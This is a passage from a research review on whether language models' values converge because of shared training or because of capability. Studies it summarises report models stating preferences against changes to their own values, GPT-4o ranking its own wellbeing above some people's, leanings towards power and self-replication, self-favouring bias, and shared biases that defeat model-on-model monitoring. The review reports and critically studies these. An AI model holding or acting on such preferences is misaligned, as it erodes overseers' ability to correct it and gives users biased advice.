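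Overlapping web text is a plausible explanation, but Fortier and colleagues didn't examine the pretraining data in detail. In a preliminary analysis, how often an image appeared in pretraining text did not by itself predict how often models would use it. They also suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting because its pretraining data contained more assistant-style text. If so, a base model may already have learned from other assistants' outputs, and the effects of web text and distillation would be hard to separate.

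### Pretraining or post-training?

*Value Drifts* attributes most of a model's stances to example answers, while *Is Convergence Inevitable?* traces shared habits to pretraining. Both results can hold if the amount of post-training on a subject matters. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples, and Liu and colleagues used 25 rewordings of each survey question. A single metaphor had little effect unless the model already tended to use it. Post-training probably determines the answer when many examples agree, while habits from pretraining persist on subjects that post-training rarely covers.

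This would make pretraining a plausible source of agreement on many of the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, as Mazeika and colleagues suspected. Developers are unlikely to write many training examples about whether a model would like a kayak. Post-training is a more likely source of agreement on politics, refusals and other topics that developers deliberately address.

The survey experiment is a rough check on whether pretraining gave all three base models a strong lean towards one party. Such a lean should have affected their answers to questions that the training data didn't cover. Averaged over the 11 mixtures, which favour the two parties equally, the models' agreement with Democrats on those questions was between 49.8 and 55.0 per cent. Any shared lean from pretraining was therefore either small or easy for post-training to overwrite.

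### From small open models to proprietary ones

The experiments that trained models on opinions used base models with at most 8 billion parameters. Companies train much larger models on data they don't release, often in more stages. The experiments may show that a form of training can make models alike, but not how much it contributed to the resemblance between, say, GPT and Claude models.

Some results hold in more realistic conditions. Liu and colleagues still found amplification when they mixed general tasks into the opinion data and when they started from finished assistants. The similarity after supervised fine-tuning also appeared in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post that reports that supervised fine-tuning is similarly important to the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

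None of these experiments explains why models' values would become more similar as capability grows. To investigate this, researchers could train models of many sizes on the same data and check whether the larger ones have more similar values. Bhatia and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger model from each family on the same examples, so their data could allow a first comparison, but a range of 3 to 8 billion parameters is too narrow to establish a trend.

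## Whether capability itself draws models to the same values

The attractor explanation is that capability itself draws models towards certain values. This would explain any increase in similarity between models' values as capability grows. Three arguments for it are that better reasoners discover moral facts, that certain norms help any intelligent agents cooperate, and that capable models form the same picture of the world and acquire shared values along with it.

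### Discovering moral facts

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) compares such moral truths to mathematical ones. If a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial all prove a theorem correctly, they reach the same result, and they might likewise reach the same moral conclusions. She thinks moral realism would give humans and AIs a decent chance of agreeing, but not a guarantee, because it is unclear how anyone discovers moral truths.

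The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain normally, except for pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference, and that a vastly intelligent machine would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and that paperclips, the usual example of a pointless goal, are not. He gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50 per cent.

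*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) argues that it is not, but begins with an intuition in the view's favor, that smarter people are better at moral reasoning. It cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Those scientists also had human emotions and upbringings, so their record can't show where intelligence would lead without them.

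If this argument is right, capable models should agree with each other. They should also correct moral mistakes that are common in their training text, because they would have access to facts that the writers missed.

### Norms that help agents to cooperate

Sekatskaya also describes how values could converge even if moral realism is false. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies independently because both have to move through water. Norms might converge similarly if any group of intelligent agents needs them to survive. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, since a social species without one would probably die out.

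The argument depends on which agents need each other's cooperation. A rule that protects members of a group may not protect outsiders, and AIs could cooperate with each other without including people. Sekatskaya limits her claim to societies where cooperation benefits everyone involved. She also points out that people can't quickly rewrite their brains, whereas an AI in control of its own servers could delete a norm once it no longer needed human help. She thinks such an agent could still choose to keep the norm if it valued what the norm protects, but it would need to have that value already.

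Sekatskaya adds that models may absorb cooperative norms from human writing, which reflects how people evolved to live together. This is a form of the shared-training explanation, because the shared values would come from the training text.

Selection could also favour less friendly values. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay, considers agents that compete and improve themselves. An agent that wants only paperclips has to keep translating that goal into new terms as its understanding of physics changes, and it may lose to rivals that value intelligence for its own sake. The essay therefore proposes that agents ultimately converge on valuing intelligence itself. A commenter objected that ants are very successful without being clever, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few sophisticated ones.

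Neither argument fits today's models well. Companies decide which models to train further and release, so selection favours whatever they and their customers want. Models don't survive by cooperating with one another or by winning contests between self-modifying agents.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

The main objection to all these arguments comes from the orthogonality thesis. A machine could know exactly what people value, and even what is morally right, without any motive to pursue it. A skilled fraudster, for example, understands honesty well enough to imitate it and uses that understanding to deceive.

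*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies this objection to a superintelligent Go-playing machine imagined by Müller and Cannon, who argued that it would refrain from killing all humans. The paper grants that the machine could work out the truths that count against doing so, but asks why it would care about them. Moral discovery would be enough to stop the machine only if the right versions of three disputed views were true:

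- Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false.
- Moral internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act to be wrong has some motive not to do it.

Dung argues that people who rely on internalism misunderstand what it implies. Suppose a machine predicts perfectly which acts are wrong but has no motive to avoid them. If internalism is true, the machine doesn't sincerely judge those acts to be wrong. This conclusion concerns how we describe the machine, and doesn't give the machine the missing motive or make it less capable.

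Supporters of the attractor explanation concede much of this. Sekatskaya writes that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to act on it, and according to the essay on selection pressure, a mind can understand human morality perfectly without adopting it. Bentham's Bulldog disagrees, arguing that a fully rational agent would also want what is worth wanting. The dispute is therefore partly about what "rational" means. If being rational includes having the right goals, a very capable planner with bad goals isn't fully rational, but it is just as dangerous.

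The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't support the conclusion *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) draws from it, that we should expect no correlation between a machine's intelligence and its alignment with our values. Height and foot size are correlated, for example, even though a tall person can have small feet.

### Shared pictures of the world

Mazeika and colleagues suggested that models' evaluations may become similar as their internal descriptions of the world do. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of the claim about internal descriptions in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that AI models' representations, the lists of numbers they use to encode inputs, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of people who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the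 analogy, the shadows are training data, and models learn more and more about the reality that produces them.

To test this, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training goals. For each image, they listed the other images that a model represented as most similar, then measured how much two models' lists overlapped. Models that did well on more tasks represented images more alike. The researchers also compared how language models represented Wikipedia captions with how vision models represented the pictures those captions describe. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models.

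They offer three reasons for this. Each new task rules out some ways of representing the world, so models that can do many tasks have fewer options left. Larger models can represent a wider range of solutions, so they are more likely to include the best one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated, for two reasons:

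- **Width.** Larger models usually encode each input with more numbers. On many measures, the similarity expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is how many numbers the model uses per input and n is how many inputs the researchers compare.
- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 20-layer models give 400 comparisons and two 80-layer models give 6,400, so the deeper pair has many more chances of a high score.

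Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the data, for example by pairing each caption with the wrong picture, and calculating the similarity again. They repeat this many times to see what scores unrelated representations would get, and count a real score only if it is higher than nearly all of these. If the original study reported the best match between layers, they also use the best match from each shuffle.

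After this correction, most of the convergence disappears on global measures, which compare the overall arrangement of the inputs. The overlap in which inputs are nearest neighbours remains significant, but the similarity in their exact distances does not. Two models might both put dogs near wolves and guitars near violins, but differ in where they place the animals relative to the instruments. Measures of nearest neighbours are also less prone to chance similarity. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, unrelated models would share only 1 per cent of neighbours on average. Since Huh and colleagues mainly used a measure of this kind, the correction weakens their broad claim more than it weakens their experimental results.

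Even perfect similarity between representations wouldn't show that models share values. The comparison of representations starts by measuring the similarity between inputs i and j within each model:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

Here f(x) is the model's list of numbers for input x, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose one model represents the library, the park and the clinic only by their utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and another uses −1, 0 and 1. The first model's similarity between the library and the clinic is 1 × (−1) = −1. The second's is (−1) × 1, which is also −1. All the other similarities match too, so the models appear identical on this measure even though their preferences are opposite.

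Huh and colleagues' reasons for convergence also apply poorly to values. A model that represents the world badly makes worse predictions, so training corrects it. To predict what people write, a model has to represent what they value, but it doesn't have to value the same things. Shared representations could still make models' values more alike indirectly. If two models group the same situations together, similar post-training may generalize to the same new cases in both.

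### Capable models share mistakes

Two studies from 2025 find that models' remaining mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This would not need to happen if models became alike only because they were getting closer to the truth.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

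κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each answer 90 per cent of a set of two-option questions correctly would be expected to agree on 82 per cent of them if their mistakes were unrelated, because both would be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

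Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. This trend was stronger in models post-trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing a model's basic design may not be enough to make its mistakes less like those of other models.

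Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, pairs did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

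Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature adds to two models' agreement on wrong answers. In the set of 71 models, having the same developer adds about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation above average in accuracy adds about 13.5. In the larger set, the same above-average accuracy adds only 5 points, compared with 6.6 for a shared developer and 7.6 for a shared architecture. So capability predicts similar mistakes in both sets, but it has a larger effect than a shared developer only in the smaller one.

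Some of these shared mistakes may just be errors in the answer key. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so random choice among them is a low baseline for how often models would agree. A strong model may make mistakes only when a wrong option is well designed to mislead.

A third dataset comes closer to value judgements. Twenty models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. Two models of average accuracy from different companies tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates the models' shared error, because any quirk in the human ratings affects both models' differences in the same way.

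The two studies weaken the case for treating agreement between models as evidence that they have discovered moral truths. If models from rival companies can share errors about chemistry or law, they can also share a mistaken moral view. The results don't explain why models make the same errors. Comparing models from different developers reduces the influence of shared training but doesn't remove it, because companies use much of the same web text and may train on each other's outputs. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the models.

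### Models that rewrite their own instructions

If reflection draws models towards certain values, models that repeatedly revise themselves should become more alike. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

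Each model began with an empty prompt. In each round, it drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted the draft or declared that it had finished. Depending on the run, its instructions were to make itself better, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked. Three runs for each combination of model and instruction made 54 in total. Most could last up to 20 rounds, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

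A language model then helped identify the values in the first and last prompts of every run. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs. Other values were specific to some models. Claude Opus stressed humility about what it knows, GPT-4o stressed care and collaboration, GPT-5.1 stressed users' autonomy, and Grok stressed playfulness and safety. The list of shared values depends on the five-run cutoff. Helpfulness was left out only because GPT-4o mentioned it in four runs.

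The shared values were already in the first prompts the models wrote, so repeated revision didn't produce them. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, and each model's later prompts were closer to its own original answers than to any other model's. The models seem to have written down values they already had.

Revision also did not clearly bring the models together. Stroganov compared the value words in the models' final prompts using the overlap measure that Machidon and colleagues applied to moral principles. The average overlap was 0.59 for runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models, a statistically significant but small difference. The second figure is also hard to interpret alone, because two prompts would overlap by about 0.48 if each independently had a 65 per cent chance of mentioning any given category.

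The models reflected less than the number of rounds suggests. The Claude models usually stopped within three rounds. GPT-4o kept going, but when Stroganov sampled 20 changes from its self-improvement runs, a blind judge couldn't reliably distinguish the answers before and after each change. The 101-round run is therefore weak evidence that values survive long reflection.

All six models are finished assistants that their developers had trained to be helpful and honest, so shared training could explain why they agree on honesty. The experiment doesn't include base models or a range of weaker models, and it records only the content of the prompts, not whether the models act on them.

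### What the two explanations predict

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) points out that models that perfectly matched the same distribution of text would be identical. Models trained on the same text could therefore become more alike as they get better at predicting it, without capability itself drawing them to any particular values, because different text would lead them to different values.

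In practice, models don't converge steadily. The paper compares copies of a model whose training differs only in its random starting point. At some stages of training, the copies become less alike even as each gets better at predicting the target text. By the end, they agree better on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but on other words, which questions about values often depend on, they may agree less than before training began.

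To tell the explanations apart, researchers need cases in which capability and training pull in different directions.

| Case | Shared-training prediction | Attractor prediction | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on different text | Values follow the text, even in capable models | Capable models agree despite the text | One suggestive case |
| Base models | Overlapping text makes them alike, and similar post-training adds to this | Similarity in values rises with capability before post-training | In part, for metaphors but not for values |
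| Deliberately altered values | The new values last until further training changes them | Capable models return to the common values, especially when they reason | In part, in small models |
| Contested questions | Models agree where their training agrees | Agreement rises with capability, even when training differs | In part, with mixed results |

Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, gives more conservative and less secular answers, which fits the explanation that models have similar values because they have similar training. But one model can't show a trend, and Talkie may be too weak for any effect of capability on values to show up much in its answers.

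Fortier and colleagues found that base models share metaphors, which shows that models can be alike before post-training, but not that they become more alike as capability grows. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes in exams. This trend was stronger in models with post-training, which suggests that post-training contributes to it. Mistakes in exams are only indirect evidence about values.

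Liu and colleagues come closest to testing altered values in their survey experiments. They trained models to favour either US party, and the models' answers kept following the balance of the training data even when the models reasoned before answering. This is evidence against a strong pull towards common political values, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters. A supporter of the attractor explanation could reply that such models reason too poorly for the pull to affect them.

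On contested questions, the evidence is mixed. Larger models make choices closer to people's average choices on the Moral Machine dilemmas, but the surveys find no clear trend towards agreement among models. Zhang and colleagues also report that values diverge between successive releases in a model family, and they think changes in training keep shifting them. Greater capability could still draw models towards the same values, but have less effect than the changes a developer makes between releases.

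In an informal but direct test of the effect of reasoning, posted on the forum LessWrong, five models were asked whether a company should use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour. The weakest model clearly rejected this in 10 of 20 trials, and another model did so in 16 of 20. With only 20 trials per model, the apparent rise in rejections with capability could easily be chance, and the strongest model refused to answer in every trial.

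A better experiment would train two series of models, from small to large, on bodies of text that express opposite attitudes to the same questions, with identical post-training. If the difference in values between the series shrank as the models grew, that would support the attractor explanation. If it stayed the same or widened, the training text would be the more likely cause of the convergence. The researchers would have to check that the two bodies of text didn't share the values in question in less obvious passages, since people wrote both.

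## Whether the shared values are benign

Similarity between models' preferences is welcome only if the preferences are good, whatever makes them similar. A model's values count as benign here if people could safely let it act on them. At a minimum, the model would have to give people's lives equal weight unless there is a good reason not to, put people's welfare above its own, refuse to gain power by force, and let people correct its values. These preferences would also have to stay the same when questions are reworded and guide the model when something is at stake. Mazeika and colleagues tested several of these conditions, with some reassuring results and some disturbing ones.

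### How exchange rates work

To see how a model weighs different groups, Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates. An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that the model treats as equal to one unit of another. The goods include lives saved in different countries and years of healthy life for particular people. The researchers offer each good in several quantities, fit a utility to every outcome as before, and then fit a curve to the utilities of each good X:

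U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Here N is the quantity, b_X is the utility of one unit, and a_X is the slope, which controls how fast utility rises with quantity. Each doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility. The curve fits GPT-4o's utilities closely, and the researchers leave out any good it fits poorly.

Suppose two goods both have a slope of 1, and their intercepts are 2.3 and 0. One unit of the first good has a utility of 2.3. The second good reaches that utility when ln N = 2.3, which is at about ten units, so one unit of the first equals ten of the second. When the slopes are equal, the general formula is

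exchange rate = e^((b₁ − b₂)/a)

Because the formula is exponential, a small gap in utility can become a large ratio. If the slope is 0.2, a gap of 0.46 gives an exchange rate of ten to one, and the fitted utilities in *Utility Engineering* range from about −3 to 3. A model with such a low slope barely responds to the number of people. If each outcome's utility had a variance of 0.25, the model would choose to save ten people over one from the same country only 74 per cent of the time. A high exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between groups or from a weak response to the number of people, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

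If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on the quantity. Suppose the first good has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 2.3, and the second has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0. One unit of the first equals about three of the second, but 100 units of the first equal only about 32 of the second.

### Lives by country and religion

GPT-4o's choices imply that it values saving one person in Japan from a terminal illness about as much as saving ten in the United States. From most to least valued, the countries are Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A similar comparison of religions implies that it values one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

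The paper publishes rates only for GPT-4o and reports no trend with capability, so this result doesn't show that models value lives more unequally as they improve.

### What the ratios predict

Soon after the paper came out, a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to the claim that GPT-4o "is willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life. The experiment did not test whether the model would act on this ratio, which is what most readers would take the claim to mean. For example, it did not test whether the model would recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person in a war, multiply the benefits of a charity by ten if it worked in Japan, or accept ten times as many workplace deaths in a company with American staff. The commenter suggested putting the model in simulated situations like these and varying the nationalities.

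One of the researchers replied that hypothetical preferences are worth studying anyway. If a person says they hate people from a certain country, most of us would worry even without evidence of violence. This is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the ratio predicts what the model would do.

The experiments on behaviour had mixed results. Models' donation advice followed their rankings, so a preference between countries could plausibly affect advice about charities. However, models did no better work for the outcomes they preferred.

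A second critic reran the experiment with the released code and found that the ratios depend heavily on wording. The original question offers a choice between two pieces of news, such as 600 Christians saved from a terminal illness or 500 Muslims saved from one, without specifying what happens to the other group. The critic's version adds that the other group dies. The table shows the value GPT-4o puts on one life in each group, relative to the reference group.

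| Group | Reference group | Original question | Question that says who dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerians | Japanese | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Americans | Japanese | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslims | Atheists | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christians | Atheists | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The order stays the same, but the ratio falls from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives for one Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives for one atheist life. The critic doubted that the smallest remaining differences could be distinguished from equality. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of GPT-4o's preferences than for their size.

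The critic also argued that preferring one piece of news to another needn't mean valuing one life above another. News that doctors have saved an American from malaria is less clearly good than news that they have saved a Nigerian from it, because malaria is so rare in the United States that the case could be a sign of an outbreak.

The paper's first author replied that the team had deliberately asked about news, and that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so the malaria example doesn't carry over. He also said that adding "who would otherwise die" to the question made little difference. But he accepted that a model doesn't have a single utility function, and reported that letting it reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to one. If so, the largest ratios come from answers given without reasoning, and may be poor evidence about models that reason first.

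The fitted utilities also contain errors. The critic found cases where they ranked $600,000 above $800,000, although the models choose correctly between such sums when asked directly. The first author attributed these errors to noise from testing only some of the pairs. Such noise matters little for a ranking of 500 varied outcomes, but the exponential formula used to calculate exchange rates magnifies it.

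### Newer models

In late 2025, a blogger used a similar method on newer models, comparing lives by race, sex, religion and immigration status. Most models valued white people's lives less than those of other groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white person's life at one eighth of a Black person's and one eighteenth of a South Asian person's. GPT-5 valued white people's lives at about a twentieth of those of other racial groups, which it treated almost equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash and China's DeepSeek V3.1 gave nearly the same results as GPT-5. Most models also favoured women over men.

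The agreement between American and Chinese models suggests a shared bias, though Grok 4 Fast valued people about equally across race and sex. The blogger believed, without direct evidence, that Grok's developer had done this on purpose. The models also differed on immigration. GPT-5 valued most immigrants two to three times as much as native-born Americans, while DeepSeek V3.1 valued native-born Americans over four times as much as skilled immigrants.

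The most extreme ratio came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which valued undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as much as US immigration officers. With a slope of 1, this would require a utility gap of 8.9, wider than the whole range of utilities in the original study, so the ratio probably reflects a weak response to the number of people as well as a strong preference. The criticism about wording also applies to these results, because the blogger kept the original experiment's approach.

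The Center for AI Safety's dashboard covers models from 2026 but doesn't show whether these unequal weights have persisted, because its questions about countries concern trust and influence. A model could rate a country's government as less trustworthy while giving its citizens' lives as much weight as anyone else's. Unequal scores on these questions are also harder to call a flaw, since some people and governments deserve more trust than others.

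### A model's own wellbeing

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates for wellbeing, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one is a year in full health). They found what they call "a degree of selfishness" in GPT-4o, which valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American and of well-known people such as Oprah Winfrey and Joe Biden. Only Malala Yousafzai, the education campaigner, ranked higher. GPT-4o also valued the wellbeing of another AI agent above that of Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin.

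That conclusion is doubtful because the outcomes described the model only as "you". In a smaller test on GPT-4o mini, the second critic found that the model valued life years for "you" much more than for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and valued them least for an AI assistant that the question did not call "you". The model may have read "you" partly as a human being. It is also unclear what a year in full health would mean for a computer program, and no trend across models supports the finding.

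There is stronger evidence that models favour whatever they are told they are. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of positive and negative words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each. A model with no preference would put its own name beside positive words and its rival's beside negative ones about half the time. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 followed this pattern for 87 to 98 per cent of the words.

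The preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o through the API. They suspected that the model didn't know its name there because it lacked the system prompt that identifies it as ChatGPT. So they added one line to the instructions, giving the model either its real name or the name of the rival in the comparison. The table shows the percentage of words the model matched in favour of its real name.

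| Comparison | No name given | True name | Rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT or Gemini | 52.7 | 94.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o: GPT or Claude | 51.3 | 91.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini or GPT | – | 98.9 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini or Claude | – | 89.5 | 11.8 |

The preference shifts to match the name the model is given, even though its parameters stay the same. It also appeared when the comparison included an invented model called Kingo, which the models could not have learned about in training. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models gave similar results.

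Lehr and colleagues tested whether merely mentioning a name makes a model favour it. Telling models "You are not ChatGPT" did not make them favour ChatGPT, and often made them favour the other name. To test whether the models were playing a part to please the user, the researchers told them to be neutral and unbiased. Gemini's preference didn't change. This makes deliberate role-play less likely, but the models could still have learned from human writing that people speak well of themselves and their employers.

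Matching words with names has no consequences, but Lehr and colleagues report that the bias also appears when models assess job candidates and proposals for AI technology. A company that uses a model to choose between AI products could therefore get a biased recommendation.

Self-preference also complicates the idea of shared values. If GPT favours GPT and Claude favours Claude, the two models share a disposition that puts them in conflict, like two people who each want the last seat on a train. Their answers would agree if a test referred to "your own company" but not if it named the companies.

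### Politics, power and changes to a model's values

The findings in *Utility Engineering* about a single model need to be kept separate from those that compare many models. The last column of this table gives the correlation with MMLU scores where the researchers report one.

| Finding | Models it describes | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal weight on lives | GPT-4o | – |
| Own wellbeing above some people's | GPT-4o | – |
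| Similar political preferences | Most models on the plot | – |
| Preference for coercive power | Models compared by capability | −0.64 |
| Preference for non-coercive power | Models compared by capability | 0.12 |
| Preference for spreading similar AIs | Models compared by capability | 0.20 |
| Acceptance of changes to its values | Models compared by capability | −0.64 |

The main dimension on the plot of policy preferences separates left from right and accounts for 74 per cent of the variation. Mazeika and colleagues connect the tight cluster of models with earlier reports that models lean left. In the value surveys, models also favoured self-expression more than most people do. A political lean isn't harmful in itself, since any position on a contested policy will match some people's views and not others'. The worry, as with moral dilemmas, is a loss of variety.

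The researchers scored each of the 500 outcomes by how much power it would give an AI, and correlated these scores with each model's utilities. They scored coercive power, which depends on physical force, separately from other kinds. More capable models tended to oppose coercive power more strongly, which is the most reassuring trend in the paper, but a few capable models favoured it.

Models moderately favour non-coercive power, whatever their capability. This is weak evidence that they seek power, because many outcomes that would give an AI power are attractive for other reasons. Half a million dollars or a senior job at Google, for example, would appeal to most of the people whose writing the models learned from.

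The researchers also scored outcomes in which an AI reproduces. Each score is the new AIs' similarity to the model multiplied by how much the outcome helps them spread. Models moderately favour outcomes with high scores. This preference has a correlation of 0.20 with capability, which is too weak to establish a trend in a sample this small, although the researchers say in one place that the preference grows with capability.

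To test whether models accept changes to their values, Mazeika and colleagues describe futures in which a model's preference has reversed. Suppose a model gives a fall in poverty a utility of 2 and a kayak a utility of 0. A future in which it would prefer the kayak is a reversal with a severity of 2, the gap between the two utilities. The researchers fit utilities to many such futures, and a model's score is the correlation between those utilities and severity. A score of zero means severity makes no difference, and a negative score means the model dislikes severe reversals more than mild ones. Scores fall as models become more capable.

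This trend could partly come from stronger models giving steadier answers, because random error in weak models' utilities pushes their scores towards zero. But the same error should also shrink weak models' scores for non-coercive power, and those scores show no clear trend. The result is only a stated preference, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present-day models actively resist changes.

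A model with good values may also dislike having them changed, just as anyone who cares about poverty would be sorry to learn that they will one day care more about kayaking. But a model with bad values would have the same reason to keep them, and people might not discover the mistake until the model already opposed correction. A benign model would therefore have to accept correction even when it expected to dislike the result.

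### Charities and careers

More favourable evidence comes from an informal test in May 2026. A forum user asked seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI where they would give money and which jobs are morally best. Some models answered at more than one reasoning level, which made ten sets of answers. All ten recommended global health charities, and eight put them first. On careers, seven ranked work on catastrophic risks from AI first or second, and most also listed other threats to humanity's survival.

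Five of the answers about money and seven of those about careers relied on principles from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Most of them didn't name the movement. Other users got similar answers about money from Chinese models. The tester used private browsing, which doesn't always hide a user's custom instructions from the model. But another user repeated the question about money without that problem and got the same pattern.

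The results depend on how people ask. When one commenter wrote to Gemini as a parent whose child had just been to hospital and who now wanted to help others, its replies contained nothing like effective altruism. The commenter suggested that effective altruists produce most online writing about where to give when the donor has no particular cause in mind, so models may be repeating the most common answer. That would fit the shared-training explanation.

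Most people would support saving lives cheaply and preventing catastrophes. Putting these aims first is more controversial, because many people think they owe more to their family, neighbours or religious community. Only three of the ten answers about money mentioned animal welfare. Models' preferences show most clearly in their behaviour when they give donation advice, so even a well-meant consensus among them could direct a great deal of money to the same few causes.

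### When models share a flaw

If only one of ten equally popular models undervalues people from a certain country, a tenth of users get biased advice, and they can discover the problem by asking another model. If all ten have the same bias, every user gets biased advice, and asking another model will seem to confirm it.

A shared flaw also weakens automated checks. Suppose an aid agency uses one model to recommend grants and another to flag unfair recommendations. If 10 per cent of the first model's recommendations are unfair and the second misses a tenth of these, 1 per cent of all recommendations are unfair and go unflagged. If the second model has the same bias and flags none of them, the figure is 10 per cent.

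By the same reasoning, good values are more useful when models share them. If every model opposes coercive power, someone who wants help with a violent plan can't simply switch to another developer's model. A flaw that models share may also have a shared cause, such as a widely used dataset, that developers could fix together.

The seriousness of a shared flaw depends on what it leads models to do. Wang and colleagues found that many models avoid tedious work and giving unwelcome honest answers, which is annoying but rarely dangerous. Valuing some human lives more than others could do much more harm if models allocated medicine or aid on that basis. Among the worrying findings, self-preference has the best evidence of being shared, because it appeared in eight models and followed an experimental change.

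### Retraining on a simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues argue that developers should change a model's utilities directly, which they call utility control. They propose aligning the utilities with the judgement of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot who discuss a contested question and try to agree on an answer. They tested the idea with a simulated assembly.

For each of 12,746 questions comparing two outcomes, Llama 3.3 70B simulated six US citizens, who each voted for one outcome. Their age, occupation, income and other details came from census data, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to the Democrats or the Republicans. If four of the six chose the first outcome, the target probability for that outcome was 4/6.

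The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 of the questions to reduce this error:

Error = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Here p is the assembly's share of votes for the first outcome and q is the model's probability of choosing it. The error is smallest when q equals p, so training teaches the model to copy both which side won and how divided the assembly was. A second term keeps the model's internal activations close to their original values to protect its other abilities.

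On the remaining 2,550 questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The model also moved away from the cluster of other models on the political plot. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that the new preferences extend beyond the training questions.

The test on held-out questions is fairly easy. The questions draw on only 373 outcomes, so each outcome appears in about 68 questions, and nearly all the outcomes in the test probably also appeared in training. When the model answered in its own words, it named its top-ranked option 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before retraining, so the new utilities predict its open answers slightly less well than the old ones did. The researchers present equal exchange rates between countries as a goal of utility control, but they don't report exchange rates for the retrained model.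 They also don't report whether it became more willing to accept changes to its values.

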